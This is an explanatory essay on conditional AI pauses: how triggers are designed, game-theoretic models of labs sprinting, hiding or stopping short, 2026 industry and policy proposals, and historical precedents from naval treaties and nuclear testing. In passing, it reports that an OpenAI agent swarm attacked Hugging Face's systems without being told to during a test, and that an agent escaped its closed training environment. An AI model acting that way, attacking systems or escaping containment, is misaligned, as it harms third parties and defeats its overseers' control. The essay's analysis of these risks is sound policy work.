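# Racing to, hiding from and stopping short of the trigger in a conditional AI pause

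## What is a conditional AI pause, and who has proposed one?

A conditional AI pause is a halt or slowdown of AI development that takes effect only if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger could be a model showing a dangerous ability in a test, a company starting a training run above a certain size, or a rival drawing close to the leader. An unconditional pause, or moratorium, starts on a set date, regardless of what AI models can do.

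A conditional pause appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, since someone who expects the trigger never to go off gives up very little by agreeing to it. One problem is that the companies that would have to stop also control most of what sets off the trigger, including how fast they work and what they tell outsiders.

### The parts of the rule

Alder and Birch are two invented companies whose models are the best in the world. Those models make up the frontier, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, released or not. A company can use a new model in-house before selling it, so outsiders cannot identify the frontier from the products on sale.

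A pause rule for Alder and Birch has to settle five things:

- The line. This is what must happen for the pause to begin, for instance a model breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. To find out, someone runs a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do.
- Who has to stop when a model crosses the line. It may be the company that built the model, or everyone.
- The date on which the rule takes effect. If Alder and Birch sign in March and the rule applies from September, they have six months in which nothing binds them.
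- The baseline, meaning the date or level from which a limit is measured. "No model more than a tenth better than the best one of 1 January" has 1 January as its baseline. A fixed line, such as the break-in test, needs no baseline.
- The rule for resuming. Someone has to decide what evidence of safety is enough, and who judges it.

Proposals differ most on who has to stop, and three kinds of trigger cover the main possibilities.

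An "own trigger" binds only the developer whose model crosses the threshold. For example, if Alder's model passes the break-in test in May, Alder stops training, while Birch, whose model fails the test, continues.

A shared trigger binds every participant as soon as any one of them crosses the line. When Alder's model crosses it in May, both companies stop, even though none of Birch's models can break into anything.

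A closeness trigger requires the leading company to pause once a rival comes within a set distance. For example, a company called Alder might lead its rival Birch by twelve points on an agreed test and promise to pause if Birch gets within four. If Birch does, Alder has to pause even if neither company has built anything that fails a safety test. The rationale is that a leader is most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind.

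### The proposals of 2023

The case for a conditional pause took shape in 2023, against two alternatives. One was iteration, in which developers release a model, watch for harm, fix what goes wrong and repeat. This lets them catch small harms before they grow into large ones, but unlike a conditional pause, it sets no point at which they must stop, even if they have a model that looks as if it could be very dangerous.

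The other alternative was a moratorium, such as a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. There were several arguments for waiting for a trigger instead. Safety researchers would have stronger models to study during the pause. More evidence of danger would have accumulated by then, so people would be more willing to pause and the pause would probably last longer. Society would have some experience of living with the technology. And a conditional rule would be easier to pass, because nobody would have to give up something they were already doing.

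The same argument came with three concessions. A moratorium is simpler to explain, a conditional pause might not trigger in time, and a simpler rule is harder to game. The proposed remedy for late triggering was to set the threshold low. One suggestion was to stop as soon as a model could do ten of the tasks in an early battery that tested whether AI systems could survive and copy themselves without human help. The answer on gaming was more of a hunch that the leading companies cared at least somewhat about safety and would probably not game such a rule in the short term, though gaming might become a big problem later. This answer depended on the people running a few companies in 2023, and it is the weakest part of the case. Even supporters gave some weight to the objections that a pause gives less cautious developers time to catch up and that progress may leap ahead once it ends.

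*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was the fullest design of the period and proposed five steps. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses. Other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too. During the pause, the developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds. Because one developer's failure also leads the others to pause, the trigger is shared rather than each developer's own.

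Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, the developer would stop training and fine-tuning the failed model and similar ones, withhold them from release, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and publish no related research. They were less sure whether the developer should also stop doing that research. They also advised developers to plan in advance what other projects could use the idle computers, and not to promise customers a release date.

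Alaga and Schuett left the hardest part open, as they acknowledged. They wanted the line high enough that pauses, which are very intrusive, would be rare, but low enough to catch every dangerous model. They did not say where to set it between those two aims, or how similar two models must be for a pause on one to extend to the other. Both gaps matter to a company deciding how to behave near the line, because a vague line leaves room to argue about which side a model is on.

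They expected some developers to skip the tests, because testing takes time and companies want to release quickly. By default, nothing would stop those developers. The remedies they listed include whistleblower programmes, outside bodies with the right to read documents and interview staff, and contractual or legal penalties. These remedies grow stronger across the four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

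Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts could agree with this while differing on which capabilities are dangerous enough, and agreeing in a survey does not commit anyone to pausing.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

For a while the industry moved away from binding itself. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy containing that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is nearly the reverse of a closeness trigger, under which a nearby rival makes the leader stop. The change also shows how little a voluntary pledge binds a company that can rewrite it alone.

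In July, employees of the frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The signatories feared that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, so that society would have "the option to buy time", but they did not ask for a pause. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

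In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being told to, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

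Amodei also explained why he had seen little value in a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He thinks today's models can teach them more, and that even a year or two of delay, used well, would greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of a conditional pause gave much the same reason in 2023 for stopping later.

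On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the Associated Press reported, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

Both of the leading companies have since held back some of their own work. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). Each company decided for itself when to stop and will decide when to resume.

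Two proposals appeared within hours of each other on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The Business Times reported that Amodei wants the government to have the power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, and wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to train its successors. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) added that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. Such a threshold is effectively a conditional pause, because it stops a company until it has shown enough safety.

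Yet in the same essay Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He therefore objects to a full stop now but leaves room for a conditional one. The trigger is peculiar, however, because it applies only to Anthropic and depends on its leaders changing their minds, which no outsider can test.

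In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build the technology safely, or why the company would notice in time if it could not. He also asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out, so the answer would show how much of Amodei's case rests on rivals and how much on the benefits of AI and his confidence in building it safely.

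Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made the second proposal that day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to the summary in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure, and they tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they do not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Of the five parts of a pause rule, their proposal has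 a rule for resuming and a rough outline of a line.

Some lawmakers want a simpler rule that doesn't depend on a bad evaluation result. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright.

The best reason to prepare a conditional pause, even for someone who hopes never to use it, is that nobody can build one quickly. Tests, inspectors and a legal footing all take time, and a government that starts on them after an alarming result would be too late. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, said in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the world needs the tools for pacing the riskiest capabilities before it has to use them. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, also signed *Pacing the Frontier* but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

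### Who could bind whom

A company can bind itself by a public pledge, companies can bind one another by contract, a country can bind companies by statute, and countries can bind one another by treaty. Pledges are quick to make but weak, as Anthropic showed when it rewrote its policy. A statute applies even to companies that never volunteered, but only within the country's borders. The Business Times judged that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern had made American safety legislation more likely.

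A treaty could also cover China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the easiest step to agree on with China would be a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

US antitrust law is an obstacle to a pause agreed by contract between companies. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by rivals to slow their progress together could count as a restriction on output, and the firm thinks that if a court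 saw it that way, no safety argument would be likely to save it. A pledge to "collectively slow capability development" looks far worse to a judge than a joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own timetable. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

A shared trigger carries more legal risk than a company's own trigger. A company that adopts its own trigger alone makes no agreement with a rival, so the antitrust problem hardly arises. This fits Altman's remark, reported by ABC News, that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A shared trigger is almost by definition an agreement among competitors. Alaga and Schuett hoped that sending notice of a failed test through a third party, such as a common auditor, would ease some of the antitrust concerns. Amodei expects that some forms of coordination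 will need government support. Companies left to themselves will therefore tend to adopt their own triggers, and a shared trigger will probably have to come from the state.

Whoever writes the rule, it can distort developers' behavior in three ways. They may sprint, working faster than they otherwise would because a limit is coming. They may hide their progress so that nobody learns they have crossed the threshold. Or they may stop just short of the threshold and keep a model almost as dangerous as one that would have triggered the pause.

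## Why would a coming pause make developers speed up?

A pause that freezes every developer where it stands makes a lead last. Normally a lead of a few months soon disappears, because the lab behind can copy what works, hire the leader's engineers or spend more. But if Alder and Birch sign in March and freeze in September with Alder ahead, Birch can't catch up in any of these ways until the pause ends. Any progress Alder makes before September keeps winning it customers throughout the pause, so a longer pause makes the same lead worth more.

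### The sprint in numbers

Suppose the two labs are equally capable six months before the freeze. At normal speed, a lab gains 1 unit of capability a month. A lab that sprints gains 1.5, but over six months it loses an extra 6 points to rented chips, overtime and neglected customers. On the day of the freeze, the lab in front gains 4 points for each unit of its lead, and the lab behind loses 4.

A lab working at normal speed has 6 units by the freeze, and a lab that sprints has 9, but sprinting deducts 6 points from its score. If Alder sprints alone, it leads by 3 units and gains 12 points, or 6 after the deduction, while Birch loses 12. If both sprint, neither has a lead and each loses 6 points.

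| | Birch keeps normal speed | Birch sprints |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps normal speed** | Alder 0, Birch 0; frontier at 6 | Alder −12, Birch 6; frontier at 9 |
| **Alder sprints** | Alder 6, Birch −12; frontier at 9 | Alder −6, Birch −6; frontier at 9 |

If Birch keeps normal speed, Alder gets 6 points by sprinting and 0 by not sprinting. If Birch sprints, Alder loses 6 by sprinting and 12 by not sprinting. Alder is 6 points better off sprinting whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both sprint and end up worse off than if neither had, and the frontier freezes at 9 units instead of 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) used the term for the real companies' position.

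The higher frontier matters because a pause does less good the later it comes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a scenario in which AI developed at full speed would go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months. A 12-month pause at the start removes about seven times as much risk as it adds, because the model in use during the pause is still fairly safe. If the same pause starts after about month 13, it adds more risk than it removes. These numbers come from one scenario, but the reasoning is general, because a pause prolongs exposure to whatever model already exists and a sprint beforehand makes that model stronger.

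The value of 4 points a unit depends on how long the pause lasts. If a unit of lead earns a third of a point a month, 4 points corresponds to a 12-month pause. A sprint gains 3 units but uses up 6 points, so it is worthwhile only if a unit is worth more than 2 points, which requires a pause of more than six months. With a three-month pause, nobody would sprint. With a two-year pause, a lone sprinter would gain a net 18 points. Lengthening the pause to help safety researchers therefore also raises the reward for sprinting. The calculation assumes that the rule counts progress up to the start date, which it would not do with a backdated baseline.

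Now suppose the rule has a shared trigger instead of a fixed date, and both labs must stop as soon as either reaches 6 units. At normal speed they get there together after six months. If Alder sprints alone, it gets there in four months, when Birch has 4 units. Alder's lead of 2 units is worth 8 points and its shorter sprint loses it 4, so it still gains by sprinting. The frontier stops at 6 units, as the rule intended, but two months sooner, so society has two fewer months to prepare.

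Under an own trigger, Alder has no such reason to hurry to the line, because crossing it would stop Alder while Birch carried on. Under a closeness trigger, both labs have a reason to speed up, because Alder can avoid a pause by pulling further ahead and Birch can force Alder to pause by catching up.

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, where the Kyoto and Copenhagen agreements left binding commitments to a later negotiation. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, Beccherle and Tirole (2011) analysed what countries do in the meantime. Countries would pollute too much anyway, since each hopes that others will cut emissions, but they also try to improve their position in the coming negotiation, which makes the delay more harmful. Beccherle and Tirole conclude that emissions stay high even after the agreement. The same incentive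 applies to a pause whose terms are still open, since a lab or country that is further ahead when the terms are negotiated can hope for better ones. This is a theoretical result, though, like the payoff table, and only the history of earlier limits can show whether people act on such incentives.

### Where the reasoning can fail

Sprinting makes sense only if a freeze is likely enough. If the freeze doesn't happen and a lead is then worth nothing, Alder has wasted 6 points. The expected gain from sprinting is 12 points multiplied by the chance of a freeze, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above one half. But a lead has some value without a freeze too, and if each unit of lead is then worth 1 point, the break-even chance drops to one in three.

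There has been plenty of reason to doubt that a pause will happen. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The antitrust risk that Holland & Knight describe is another reason to expect that companies won't manage a joint pause by themselves. But after the Hugging Face attack, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios.

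Anthropic has slowed down by delaying its next model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company has also shifted dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. This shows that a leading lab will sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. It is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if a binding freeze were six months away, because the company faced no such deadline.

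An unpredictable start date also weakens the incentive to speed up, if leads wear off before the freeze. Suppose Birch copies each of Alder's advances after six months. A month of sprinting loses Alder 1 point and gains it half a unit, which is worth 2 points if the freeze arrives before Birch has copied it. Sprinting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a freeze within the next six months is above one half. If the date is announced, Alder can save its sprinting for the last six months and be sure of the reward. If the freeze is equally likely to start at any time in the next three years, the chance of it starting within six months is one in six at first, so Alder initially does better to work normally.

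That holds only until 12 months of the three years remain. From then on the chance is above one half, and Alder again has reason to sprint. A secret date inside a known window therefore postpones the rush. If the freeze had no last possible date and a steady chance of less than about 11 per cent a month, Alder would never have a reason to start. But real triggers are unlikely to seem that random to a developer. Alder knows better than any regulator how close its models are to the line, so it may foresee a date that surprises the public.

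A lead can also shrink during the pause. If Birch secretly keeps working and closes a quarter of a unit a month, a 3-unit lead is gone after a year. Alder's lead then averages half its original size, so it earns 6 points instead of 12 and only just breaks even on the sprint. If Birch catches up any faster, Alder loses by sprinting. Better enforcement of the pause therefore strengthens the incentive to sprint beforehand.

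How quickly real leads would shrink is in dispute, and most estimates concern a leader that stops while others continue:

- Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, starts from an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could draw level in a little over two years. He expects progress to slow during a pause, since fewer people and chips would be working on better methods, although AI that does research could push the other way.
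- In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another of Gan's papers, a rival six months behind overtakes a leader that pauses alone after about 12 months. That is largely an input, because Gan sets the rival's catch-up time in advance.
- ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six or seven months behind American ones, and 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models and from methods that American labs have already proved. If the leaders stop releasing models, the followers have less to learn from, and the lead may hold up better than people expect.

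In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, computing power keeps growing while a lab waits, so the lab works faster when it resumes. If the pace had doubled, Alder's 3-unit lead would shrink from three months of work before the pause to six weeks after it. A lab that speeds up before the pause therefore has to get most of the benefit during the pause.

The payoff table also leaves out danger. Suppose a frontier at 9 units instead of 6 carries a risk of disaster that would lower each lab's payoff by X points on average. A lone sprinter then gets 6 minus X, so if X is above 6, Alder would rather keep normal speed as long as Birch does. But if Birch sprints, the frontier goes to 9 anyway. Alder loses X whatever it does, and sprinting still leaves it 6 points better off. So there are two stable outcomes, in which either both labs sprint or neither does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt,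 after hunters who can bring down a stag only together.

Carlsmith thinks AI development may well look like this. In his illustration, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if you build superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither of you rushes. You do better to rush if your competitor is rushing, but if they hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may outweigh whatever you gain by winning. Going slowly becomes best whatever the other side does if a second racer adds enough danger of its own. The two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has a similar pattern, with racing as the only outcome when disaster risk is low and pacing as the only outcome when it is high.

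This softens the prisoner's dilemma but doesn't remove the problem, because each lab has to believe in the danger and believe that its rival does too. Carlsmith points out that someone who thinks the risk isn't real will rush regardless, and wouldn't even want a deal in which everybody slows down.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

A lab may hurry because it wants commercial leadership or because it ignores danger that falls mostly on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two. In the model, three labs go through the same 18-month period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses one share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable for the whole period. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest goes to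 serving customers.

Danger comes from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers, so a slower lab reaches each capability level better prepared but spends longer there. A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. Otherwise, one lab wins a prize for commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a lab's odds. In the fitted version, a lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 per cent of the time instead of a third of the time.

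Gan then asks how large a cut in danger would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For a racing lab the answer is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ how strongly a month's head start improves the odds, and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, it comes to about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all the labs so as to maximise their joint payoff, the answer is just r, or 0.25 per cent. A racing lab therefore turns down delays that the three together would gladly take.

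| Situation | Computing power spent on research | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed, but each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Prize for speed, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the extra risk comes from the prize depends on which problem is removed first. Removing the prize first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between 75 per cent and the chance under the common rule. If labs first start counting all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply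 each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger it adds gives three times the relative weight to every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

These figures describe a scenario, and several of the most striking are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until they choose to do so, which makes the racing speed an input too. The model's results are the comparison with a common rule and the split between causes, and the split changes with the assumptions. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 per cent, the prize explains 69 per cent of the gap if removed first, 20 per cent if removed second and 44 per cent on average. If the risk is below about 12 per cent,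 or the stretch is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs spend the assumed half of their computing power on research.

The same caution applies to the 69 months. A research share of 0.06 per cent is practically a halt, and it looks ideal partly because the labs' payoffs leave out the income from serving customers and the public's loss from waiting for better AI. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best result is 30 months with a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

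Labs in Gan's model cannot sprint as they do in the payoff table, because each has one research share for the whole period and no start date to beat. The model is still useful for gauging how strongly labs want a lead, which a freeze would prolong. It also suggests a limit on how much a sprint could speed up research, because it assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace. On that assumption, a lab that went from using half its computing power for research to using 95 per cent would work about 38 per cent faster, compared with 50 per cent in the Alder and Birch example. Six months at that pace would still give a lone sprinter a lead worth 9 points, more than it would lose by sprinting.

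In Gan's model, making AI safer doesn't stop labs from racing and can make them race harder. When every lab must spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the rule allows. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent, against 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety spending. Publishing every finding immediately would work much better, because no lab could get ahead and they would all slow to the common rule's pace on their own. Gan notes that foreign rivals would also get the findings, which the model doesn't account for.

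In Gan's model, if one lab alone drops to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, but only because their odds of winning have improved and extra speed gains them less. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That drop is 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule binding all three labs would bring. Anthropic has made a similar argument. Lawfare quotes its view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Gan's result is slightly more favourable to pausing alone.

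### When would rivals rather keep a pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that fear of catastrophe can outweigh a state's wish to win. In their model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A race that succeeds carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a pause carries none. Even if both pause, one of them eventually reaches superintelligence first, safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. Both states suffer a loss of C if control is lost.

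Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by about 4.5 when uncertainty, σ, is 0.1, and by about 2.1 when σ is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, a higher σ makes extra effort count for less, so racing helps less when it is unclear what would win the race.

For two evenly matched states, their formulas give the following values of C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1:

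| Setting | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racer if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first value, both states race. Between the two values, they are in Carlsmith's stag hunt, where each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above the second value, each pauses whatever the other does.

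Between states that trust each other, doubling the uncertainty or cutting the winner's advantage by 30 per cent lowers the bar for a pause from 1.6 to about 0.8. Uncertainty has a much larger effect where there is no trust. By the same logic, anything that makes being ahead count for more raises the bar, and a long freeze may do this by locking in a lead.

A gap between the states makes a mutual pause harder to hold, because the state that is behind must want it too. In the winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty, the laggard's threshold for pausing rises from 1.6 towards 4.2 as it falls further behind, while the leader's drops. A laggard that races causes a catastrophe only if it wins, which is unlikely, so its own racing is less of a danger to it. The leader then pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

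The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its game has a single move, with no time between signing a pause and starting it, so it can show when states would keep a pause but not whether they would rush beforehand. The 15 per cent is an assumption based on surveys of researchers.

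C is the number that matters most, but nobody has measured it for any government. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, and point to opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These show concern, but they don't show that any government cares more about avoiding a loss of control than about winning. Bessent went on to say in his September remark about China that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." In the model, that view corresponds to a winner's advantage close to 1 and a C too small to change the decision.

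## Did earlier limits set off a rush before they took effect?

Governments often announce a limit before it takes effect, so we can test the payoff table against what people did in the interval. Alder and Birch would sprint every time. Real weapons laboratories and landowners sometimes did, but power stations hardly changed what they burned, and Japan's navy once stopped work early. A burst of activity before a deadline doesn't prove much by itself, because people may have planned it anyway, so each case needs an estimate of how much they would have done without the limit.

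### Battleships in 1921

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships and battlecruisers, known together as capital ships. President Warren Harding invited them to a conference in Washington on limiting armaments, so all three knew beforehand that a limit was up for discussion. His Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the talks on 12 November 1921. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes (1921) proposed to stop building capital ships for at least ten years and scrap those under construction. Hughes argued that the only way out of the competition was "to end it now", and that rules for managing it would only prolong it.

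The United States offered to scrap 15 new ships, some over 80 per cent complete, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Britain would give up four ships it had ordered, and Japan seven, including two for which it had only gathered materials. For smaller warships, each navy could finish any vessel whose keel it had laid by 11 November, the day before Hughes spoke, so no navy could finish more ships by rushing to lay keels after hearing the terms.

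But the plan gave credit for unfinished ships. In a cable later published by the State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes explained that the choice was between competition and "stopping where we are". He had set each navy's share by its existing strength, including the completed portion of ships still under construction. On that measure Japan had closer to five tons than six for every ten American tons, and he offered six. Under such a rule, a navy that sees the conference coming gains by having more ships under construction when strength is measured.

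Britain seems to have rushed to order warships before the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 without planning to build them. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, historians agree that Britain formalised its orders for four huge ships, the G3s, a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips. The Treasury did not intend to pay for them. The resulting treaty then listed all four as ships Britain was giving up.

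The hardest argument was over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes's plan put her on the list to scrap and described her as launched, meaning afloat but unfinished, but Japan's navy had commissioned her on 24 October, 19 days before the conference opened. Japan refused to give her up, and by 30 November the talks had deadlocked. With *Mutsu* and her sister ship *Nagato*, Japan would have two ships of the newest design, while the plan left the other two navies with one each.

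Hughes met privately with the British and Japanese delegates, Arthur Balfour and Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, from 12 to 14 December. He told them that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build. They settled on this exchange:

| | Extra ships allowed | Older ships scrapped in return |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | *Mutsu* | *Settsu* |
| **United States** | *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, both already under construction | *North Dakota* and *Delaware* |
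| **Britain** | Two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each | Three ships of the King George V class, and *Erin* |

Balfour had wanted to build two of the larger G3s, but Hughes held him to 35,000 tons. The first version of the bargain let the Americans finish *Washington* instead of *West Virginia*. *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report from the time in the Papers Past archive, described *Colorado* and *Washington* as about 90 per cent complete and put the American total at 525,950 tons, up from 500,650 under the original plan. Hughes later suggested finishing whichever ship had cost the most so far, and *West Virginia* replaced *Washington*. According to another report in Papers Past, American shipbuilders had launched *West Virginia* on 19 November, a week after Hughes proposed to scrap her.

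An exemption for one finished ship led to exemptions for four more. A company that insisted on keeping a model it had completed just before an AI pause would give its rivals an argument for exemptions of their own.

The timetable does not fit well with the idea that Japan rushed *Mutsu* into service to beat the limit. In February 1921, before Harding had called the conference, a written answer in Hansard (1921), the record of the British Parliament, gave the middle of 1921 as the ship's probable completion date, and it entered service months later than that. Japan may still have hurried the final weeks. The same answer expected the other four Japanese ships under construction to take until 1923, too late for Japan to have finished them by November 1921 even by rushing.

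There was a second gap, between signing and legal effect. The powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922 but, as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States records, did not deposit their ratifications until 17 August 1923. The treaty did not formally bind anyone for those 18 months, but Japan began complying anyway. By December 1922, according to *Naval Armaments*, also in Papers Past, Japan had stopped work on the four capital ships still under construction and partly dismantled eleven others. This was probably because the treaty already settled which ships each navy could keep, so finishing a ship that would have to be scrapped would have wasted money.

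### Nuclear tests in 1958

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. On 22 August President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing from 31 October, giving American weapons laboratories ten weeks' notice.

In September and October 1958, before a pause in testing took effect, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, set off 36 nuclear tests in Nevada. The table in *Operation HARDTACK II Nuclear Events, 1958* lists 13 between 16 and 30 October, five of them on the last two days. Seven of the 13 released less energy than 1,000 tons of TNT, and one of those seven had no measurable yield.

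The United States carried out 77 nuclear tests in 1958, more than in the three previous record years combined. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the surge partly to the coming moratorium, which led the laboratories to hurry as many types of device as possible to the test range, and partly to an arms race that was reaching full speed anyway.

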